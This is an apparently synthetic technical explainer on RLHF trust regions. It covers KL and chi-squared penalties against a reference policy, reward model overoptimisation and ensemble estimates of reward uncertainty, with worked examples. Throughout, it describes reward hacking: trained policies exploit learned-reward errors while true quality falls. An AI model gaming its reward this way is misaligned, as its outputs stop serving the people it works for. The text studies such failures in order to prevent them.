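# Trust regions and policy movement limits set by reward model uncertainty

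## Why a learned reward calls for a limit on how far a policy moves

In reinforcement learning, a trust region is a limit on how far training may move a system from a given starting point. The system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well. When the score comes from the rules of a game, letting the system shift as far as it can does little harm. Often, though, the score is an estimate that engineers have fitted to a limited set of human judgements. This estimate is reliable near the examples it was fitted to but may be badly wrong elsewhere, and training a system to score well tends to move it away from those examples.

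The policy is the system being trained. It is a probability distribution over actions for a robot, or over responses y to a prompt x for a language model, where it is written π(y|x). Before this training begins, a language model has usually learned to imitate good human-written answers. A frozen copy of the model from that stage serves as the reference policy, π_ref, from which all later movement is measured.

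### From human comparisons to a reward

In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained marks to a piece of text. Choosing the better of several texts is easier, so they collected choices. Most later work asks for a choice between two responses, and turns the choices into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The formula assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference:

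P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

A reward model is a network, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Engineers train it to give high probability to the choices people made by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that adding a constant to every reward leaves this loss unchanged. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses.

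*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to summarise Reddit posts in three repeatable steps: sample summaries and have people compare them, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the policy to raise the reward model's score. The third step uses far more text than the first. Ziegler's group ran two million training episodes against reward models fitted to between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons, so no person judged most of what the policy produced. Both groups penalised movement away from the reference policy, and Ziegler's group did so partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid.

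### Measuring the movement

The penalty needs a measure of distance between two distributions, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Training raises B to 0.4 and cuts C to 0.1. Response A adds nothing to the KL divergence, because its probability has not changed and ln 1 is zero. B contributes 0.4 × ln 1.6 = 0.188, and C contributes 0.1 × ln 0.4 = −0.092. The sum is 0.096 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that always answered B would have a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Swapping the two policies in the first case gives 0.112 nats instead of 0.096, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not strictly a distance. For a real language model, one averages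 over prompts and estimates the sum from samples.

### What happens when training goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model under penalties of varying strength, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. Heavier training made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This effect, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

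Tracing the whole curve with human labels would be expensive, because detecting small differences takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true reward and called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and fitted smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the labels. Then they trained policies against the smaller models, with no KL penalty in the main runs, and tracked the gold reward during training. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference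 policy is given by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

The learned reward went on climbing with distance. The gold reward climbed, peaked and came down again. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao's group fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting value, with two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

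Here the fitted constants α and β determine the early gains and the decline, respectively. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which the literature also calls β. The gains peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that the gains fall to zero at twice the peak's d (four times its KL divergence) for best-of-n, and at e times the peak's d (about 7.4 times its KL divergence) for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

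The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined more slowly. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

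Simple noise in the learned reward would not explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high learned reward would then select partly for luck, and the gold reward would rise by only a fraction of the apparent gain, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is half when the variances are equal. This would make training less efficient, but the gold reward would still rise however hard one selected. Gao and colleagues think the fall most likely comes from responses that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those on which the reward model was fitted, though they did not test this directly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will score long answers highly even where extra length has stopped helping,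 and training will produce very long answers. If Gao and colleagues are right, a limit on movement is worth having because the reward model's error is larger on some responses than on others.

The gold reward is itself a model. It cannot reveal a gap between what labellers choose and what people want, and reward models may share errors that a human judge would not make.

Later work has confirmed the general rise and fall, though the exact formula seems less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

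The latest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reachable with any amount of selection grew very slowly, roughly as √(log M). This fit was close, although for the smallest reward model log M fitted practically as well. In their theory, which treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, the KL divergence worth allowing grows like log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy and did not train new policies, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

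One could instead keep the reward model up to date by collecting comparisons on the policy's current output. In the 2019 experiments on Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model saw only the original model's output. But collecting comparisons is expensive, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with smaller gains each round. The reward model also stays fixed between rounds, so training still needs a limit on how far the policy moves from the data.

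### Two limits that share a name

The term "trust region" came into reinforcement learning for a different problem. An algorithm that improves a policy from experience uses actions the current policy has just taken. The more a new policy differs from the current one, the less reliably those samples predict its performance. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that a new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. The constant would force tiny steps in practice, so their algorithm, TRPO, maximises the estimate while capping the average KL divergence of each step at a chosen value δ.

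PPO, the algorithm in most of the RLHF work above, gets a similar effect more cheaply. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and multiply it by the advantage A, which is how much better the action did than the average alternative. The quantity to maximise is

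min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds the ratio within the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. An action with a negative advantage earns none once it falls below 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go further without forbidding it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Limits on single steps remain in use for language models: *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the TRPO guarantee and caps the divergence between successive policies.

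Trust region methods limit how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it, so the region moves with the policy. This makes training slower and steadier, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting policy. If each step covers 0.02 nats and all steps point the same way, a hundred steps can move the policy about 100² × 0.02 = 200 nats from where it began, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. No single step would break the limit.

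Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, formulate RLHF as maximising the expected learned reward while keeping the average KL divergence from the reference policy below δ. This limits the policy's total distance from the reference policy, which stays fixed as the centre of the region. A limit on each update instead addresses stale samples, which the new policy can replace by generating more. New samples don't remove errors in the reward model, because the same model scores them. From here on, "trust region" without further qualification therefore means a limit on total distance from the reference policy.

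### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

If the limit exists because the reward model may be wrong, the kind of error matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) ties epistemic uncertainty to the parameters of a trained model, which could be estimated more precisely with more data.

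Human feedback has a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. The labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the 2019 work, where the choice was among four texts, the authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent this disagreement, since a predicted preference of 50% may be exactly right for two equally good answers. But it cannot express whether that 50%, or a confident 95%, rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating this uncertainty, observes that a standard reward model outputs a single number per response and leaves out its epistemic uncertainty.

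The two kinds of uncertainty are not always easy to separate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, notes that Bradley–Terry assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Where people differ systematically, part of what looks like noise is a pattern that a richer model could learn. Noise also makes epistemic uncertainty shrink more slowly. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, but the gold reward still improved with more data along a similar, though less smooth, curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to discount rewards during training. For a trust region, though, epistemic uncertainty is the relevant kind because it is the one that can grow as the policy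 moves away from the data.

Reward model uncertainty also varies widely between kinds of prompt. Banerjee's group trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, so the models differed only by chance. One model may score every response higher than another, which is harmless, so the group removed this effect by looking at the difference in reward between the better and the worse response to each prompt. The variance of this difference across the ten models averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

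KL divergence does not depend on this. In the example with three responses, moving probability from C to B produced a KL divergence of 0.096 nats, and moving the same amount from B to C would produce the same divergence, even if people had compared hundreds of answers like B and none like C. Gao's group had already noticed that a policy can reach a large KL divergence through changes that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is not universally the right distance.

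The penalty on policy movement can be uniform, or it can be larger where the reward model is uncertain. A uniform penalty needs no estimate of uncertainty, and it restrains the policy even where nobody has noticed that the reward is wrong. A penalty that varies with uncertainty would let the policy move freely where the comparisons support the move and restrain it elsewhere, but it depends on an uncertainty estimate that must be reliable far from the data. If the estimate is too low for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, the most harmful moves receive the smallest penalty.

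## The standard limit: a fixed KL penalty against a reference policy

Most RLHF systems use the uniform kind of penalty. Write r̂(x, y) for the reward model's score and r(x, y) for the true reward, which nobody observes during training. The policy is trained to maximise

E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The coefficient β is a price in units of reward per nat, and engineers usually fix it before training, although some adjust it along the way to hold the KL divergence near a target. A price and a cap come to much the same thing. The policy that maximises this expression at a given β is also the highest-scoring policy within its own KL divergence of the reference, so each β corresponds to a trust region of some radius.

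### The policy that the penalty produces

For a single prompt the best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write the KL divergence out as a sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

Σ_y π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β))]

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

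π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is then β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

The optimal policy reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the score. If one response scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. The policy approaches the reference as β grows, and as β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score, however rare it was under the reference. Training a language model only approximates this solution, because the same parameters determine the responses to every prompt.

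### Near the reference policy, KL is a squared distance

For small movements the formula becomes simpler still. Let δ(y) be the change in the probability of response y, so that the changes add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm, each response contributes δ(y) + δ(y)²/(2π_ref(y)) plus smaller terms. The first parts cancel in the sum, which leaves

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ Σ_y δ(y)² / π_ref(y)

In the earlier example, where 0.15 of probability moved from C to B, the approximation gives 0.09 nats, and the exact value is 0.096. The approximation also explains why Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance.

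The weight 1/π_ref(y) sets the geometry of the trust region. Adding one percentage point to a response with a reference probability of 1% costs fifty times as much as adding it to a response with 50%. Maximising the score minus β times the approximate divergence gives the best small step:

δ(y) = π_ref(y) · (r̂(y) − r̄) / β

where r̄ is the average score under the reference policy. Responses that score above average gain probability in proportion to their lead.

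1/π_ref is a sensible measure of unreliability in one case, when the reward of each distinct response is estimated separately from its own ratings. Suppose engineers drew N responses from the reference policy and had people rate them. A response with probability π_ref(y) would receive about N · π_ref(y) ratings, so the variance of its estimated reward would be proportional to 1/π_ref(y), and the KL geometry would match the uncertainty. But a reward model is a network that generalises from one response to another, so it may be accurate on a rare response that resembles many rated ones, and badly wrong on a fairly common response of a kind raters seldom compared.

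Neither formula contains anything about the reward model's reliability. Both use the score, the reference probability and β, and that is all.

### An example in which a small movement does harm

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each equally likely under the reference policy. The reward model's uncertainty is very high for the first response and fairly low for the other two.

| Response | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Variance of the estimate | True reward | Probability after training, β = 1 |
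|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.212 |

The estimates for responses 2 and 3 happen to be exactly right. The estimate for response 1 is one point too high, which is an ordinary error given its standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, the weights e^2.0, e^1.6 and e^1.2 are 7.39, 4.95 and 3.32, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

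The average estimated reward rises from 1.600 to 1.704. The average true reward falls from 1.267 to 1.232, at a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats. Changing β does not help:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 1.611 | 1.264 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 1.704 | 1.232 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.993 | 1.011 |

The true reward is below its starting value at every finite β. A larger β makes the drop smaller, but only a policy that does not move avoids it. The reward drops because the policy moves in the wrong direction. With the same KL divergence of 0.05 nats, a policy that moved mainly towards response 2 could have raised the true reward to about 1.35. Only the variances in the table indicate that response 1 is a poor choice, and the calculation does not use them.

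### What β does in training

Gao et al. (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, which affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run early. It also raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between learned and gold reward. Gao et al. warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, β controls how far the policy moves from the reference but has little effect on the gold reward at a given distance.

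Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similarly discouraging result for reasoning models in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The reward for correct answers rose throughout training, but accuracy on held-out competition problems from AIME 2024 rose and then fell. They then resumed training from the checkpoint just before the decline, using it as the reference policy and setting β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. At 0.1 and below, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, accuracy held steady but did not improve. For comparison, they report that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, used a β of 0.001.

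The group gives two explanations, the first of which is the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the trained policy's responses, so it heavily penalizes responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but only lightly penalizes dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. If the reference policy gives three responses with equal probability and the trained policy always gives the first, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite because the trained policy never gives the other two. In the experiment, raising β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) sharply but reduced KL(π_ref ‖ π) much less, which suggests that the policy had settled on a few ways of solving problems and lost the rest. The second explanation is that the penalty limits useful and harmful changes alike. A β large enough to stop the decline also stopped the learning.

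The researchers tested no KL coefficient between 0.1 and 1.0, so a workable value may lie in that range. More importantly, the reward was the same check of the final answer in training and testing, so no reward model was wrong. The policy instead failed to generalise from the training problems to new ones. The experiment therefore shows how a uniform KL penalty behaves, but not how well it protects against a faulty learned reward. To improve generalisation, the researchers included one correct response from the reference policy in every group of responses and optimised a mixture of the two policies. With 200 further training steps, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0%.

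Training without a KL penalty has become common when the reward comes from a rule that compares a final answer with the known solution. DAPO is a prominent example. The main argument for a penalty is much weaker in this setting, because the rule is as accurate on an unfamiliar line of reasoning as on a familiar one, so distance from the reference policy does not suggest that the reward may be wrong. This reasoning does not apply to a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Researchers who drop the penalty with a learned reward tend to replace it with another safeguard. For example, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) hedge against errors in the reward itself in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

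### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can also fail more severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Wealth and stock market returns are examples, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

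Their central theorem is that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof constructs such a policy by taking all responses that score above some high threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Since each of them scores more than t, they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log [(c/t) / P(score > t)]. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

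For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives one of the extreme responses 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.002 nats. Both policies gain more than 10 points of average learned reward. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats for each policy.

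If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. So nearly all of the gain in learned reward comes from errors, and the policy is essentially no better than the one it started from. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. It also proves a similar result for selecting responses above a high score, so the weakness is not specific to KL. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

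Present reward models do not seem to have such tails. The paper examined the scores two open reward models gave to random strings of text and to output from a language model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling 7B-alpha, the larger model, would score highly found one that scored 2.24, against 0.33 for ordinary output. But that string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find more dangerous strings. Bounding the reward removes the danger altogether, but it can cause problems where extremes matter. For example, a trading system with clipped profits has no incentive to take account of a ruinous loss.

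Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, in that the true reward then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Gao's group instead observed a gold reward that peaks and then declines, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any error. Hard selection on the score then favours mediocre responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, and the true reward stays bounded. This can happen without extreme errors, as long as the reward model is less accurate on some responses than on others, as in the three-response example.

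### Chi-squared divergence and the size of the reward error

If KL divergence does not control the reward error, it is natural to look for a distance that does. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward model's error on response y. Its average under the trained policy can be written as an average under the reference policy, with each response weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities:

E_π[e] = Σ_y π_ref(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)] · e(y)

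The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied here, it gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) · √(E_ref[e²])

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy and

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y)

is the chi-squared divergence. The second factor measures how accurate the reward model is on the kind of response it was fitted to. The first says how much that error can grow when the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, and they split the first factor into a part for the change in policy and a part for any change in the prompts. A reward model may therefore become unreliable after deployment even if the policy has stayed close to the reference, because users ask about different things.

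A slightly tighter bound is more useful, since only differences in reward matter. The overestimate of the policy's improvement is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. In the three-response example, the errors are 1, 0 and 0, so their standard deviation is 0.471. The policy trained with β = 1 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.103, which gives a bound of √0.103 × 0.471 = 0.151. The actual overestimate is 0.138. The estimated improvement was only 0.104, less than the bound, so even someone who knew the standard deviation of the error could not have been sure of any real gain.

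Half the χ² divergence is the approximation to KL divergence for small movements given earlier in this section, so the two limits are interchangeable near the reference policy. They differ when a rare response becomes much more common. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points but is right about everything else. The reward model's root mean square error under the reference policy is just 1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, which looks negligible, but its average score is too high by 10 points. Its χ² divergence is 100, so the bound allows an error of 10.05 points. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.002 nats but raised the χ² divergence from about 100,000 to 10 million.

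Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method, χPO, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, so that one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. χPO replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio π*/π_ref, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty allows the probability of a response to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), and the combined penalty by up to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are roughly 22,000 and 11.

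The paper shows why this matters with an example of four responses. One is safe, has a reference probability of one half and earns a reward of 0.5. Two are rare, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons; one of them earns 1 and the other 0. The fourth also earns 0. The data often contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then rank the two in the wrong order. In that case, with n = 10 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 94% of the time and earns about 0.03, while the reference policy earns 0.30. The combined penalty puts 26% on the worthless response and 72% on the safe one, and earns 0.36. The best possible β for the KL penalty reaches about 0.34, so tuning β makes up most of the difference in this simple example. The paper also constructs a more elaborate case in which DPO fails for every β, because the policy either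 follows the faulty reward too closely or stays too close to the reference.

More generally, with a suitable β, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The amount of data needed depends on that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. But a suitable β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

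In small-scale experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same β, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. Part of the gap reflects the strength of the limit rather than its shape, because at equal β χPO applies a stronger penalty and stays closer to the reference policy. But the results do show that χPO is far less sensitive to a badly chosen β.

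Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) arrived at the same divergence from a different assumption. In *Correlated Proxies* they suppose that the learned and true rewards have a correlation ϱ above zero under the reference policy, and they prove that

(true improvement) / σ_true ≥ (1/ϱ) · [ (learned improvement) / σ_learned − √((1 − ϱ²) · χ²) ]

where each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the learned reward must improve by more than 0.6 · √χ² standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. The result also suggests a penalty: subtract σ_learned · √(1 − ϱ²) times √χ² from the learned reward. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), builds on the same definition. The difficulty is that ϱ involves the true reward, so engineers have to guess it. In the three-response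 example the correlation is −0.33, and the theorem does not apply at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, using the best coefficient for each. In their RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward. That reward averaged 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the choice between them mattered little, since their averages differed by less than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27).

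Their results were much more decisive in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each moment than the reference policy, because the learned reward counted the cost of the drug. Each dose looked normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalising the difference between doses, by KL or chi-squared, did not improve on the reference policy. Penalising the difference between the situations that the two policies reached raised the true reward to −47.6 (in thousands), compared with −72.6 for the reference policy. The two penalties differ for a language model that acts over many turns, though they are the same for a chatbot that gives one response.

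A chi-squared limit does not solve the central problem of the three-response example. The bound combines the distance moved with the reward model's average error over all responses. It would be the same if the error of one point were on response 3, where it would do little harm because training makes that response rarer. Chi-squared divergence penalizes large movements towards rare responses more heavily, whether or not the reward model is accurate there. Calculating the bound also requires the average error relative to the true reward, which preference labels do not measure directly.

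### Why the KL penalty remains the default

The KL penalty has practical advantages that more refined limits must match. It uses the probabilities of each sampled response under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, which are easy to compute. It needs no second reward model or uncertainty estimate. Limiting how much the situations a policy reaches differ from those the reference policy reaches is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an additional network alongside the policy to estimate that difference.

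In practice, the KL penalty is often implemented only roughly. Training estimates the KL divergence from the log ratio, log [π(y)/π_ref(y)], of sampled responses. A few responses with extreme ratios can make this estimate very noisy, so engineers commonly clip the log ratio at some threshold ±τ. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces the noise but adds a bias that more sampling doesn't remove. They recommend clipping a larger share of responses when samples are scarce; their formula gives about 14% for 1,000 prompts with four responses each, and 4% for 10,000 prompts. Clipping also caps the penalty on any response at β · τ, however improbable the response was under the reference policy, which weakens the penalty on the responses for which KL was already too lenient.

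The best argument for the KL penalty is that it preserves qualities of the reference policy that the reward does not measure. The formula for π* implies that two responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If a reward model scores only whether an answer is correct, and the reference policy gives a correct answer in plain language twice as often as in jargon, the penalised optimum does the same. Without a penalty, any mixture of the two would score equally well, and training could drift towards jargon by accident. The KL term also prevents any response's probability from falling to zero, which can happen with a chi-squared penalty alone. This is one reason why Huang and colleagues kept a KL term in χPO.

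Real training falls short of this ideal, as the lost solution patterns in *ARMOR* show. The protection also depends on the reference policy, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. But a replacement that penalised only uncertainty about the reward would not penalise the drift towards jargon, because the reward model may accurately score both answers as correct, with little uncertainty.

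## Estimating how uncertain the reward model is

An ordinary reward model outputs a single number per response, so the variances in the three-response example have to be estimated some other way. Ensembles estimate how much that number would have changed if training had gone slightly differently, while Bayesian methods estimate how many other settings of the network would have fitted the comparisons about as well.

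### Ensembles, and why differences matter

An ensemble is a set of K reward models trained alike except for random differences, such as the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. If the members give a response y the scores r₁(y), …, r_K(y), their mean and variance are

μ(y) = (1/K) Σ_i r_i(y)

s²(y) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_i (r_i(y) − μ(y))²

The mean of the ensemble members' scores serves as the reward, and the variance serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The members should agree on a response's score when the training comparisons are enough to determine it. Otherwise, the scores depend on chance and vary between members.

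Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt:

| Member | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 2.50 | 2.83 | 0.025 |

The ensemble members' scores for each response vary widely, but every member scores response 1 about a point higher than the other response. Some members give higher scores to everything, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent.

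Such offsets do not affect the policy, because its probabilities must sum to one and whatever one response gains the others lose. Moving probability p from response 2 to response 1 changes the expected reward by p times the difference in reward, and the variance of that change is 0.025p². Adding the two variances as if the errors were independent would give 5.33p², more than 200 times the correct value. The correct formula also subtracts twice the covariance, and the covariance here is 2.65. A full description of the uncertainty therefore needs the reward covariance matrix Σ, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. If δ lists the changes in probability, the variance of the estimated gain is δᵀΣδ.

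Banerjee and colleagues measured both kinds of variance for their ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better response with a worse one for each prompt. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Variance across the ten models | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of better response, mean | 4.22 | 4.95 | 5.56 | 4.71 |
| Score of better response, median | 3.81 | 4.53 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
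| Difference in score, mean | 2.37 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| Difference in score, median | 1.38 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

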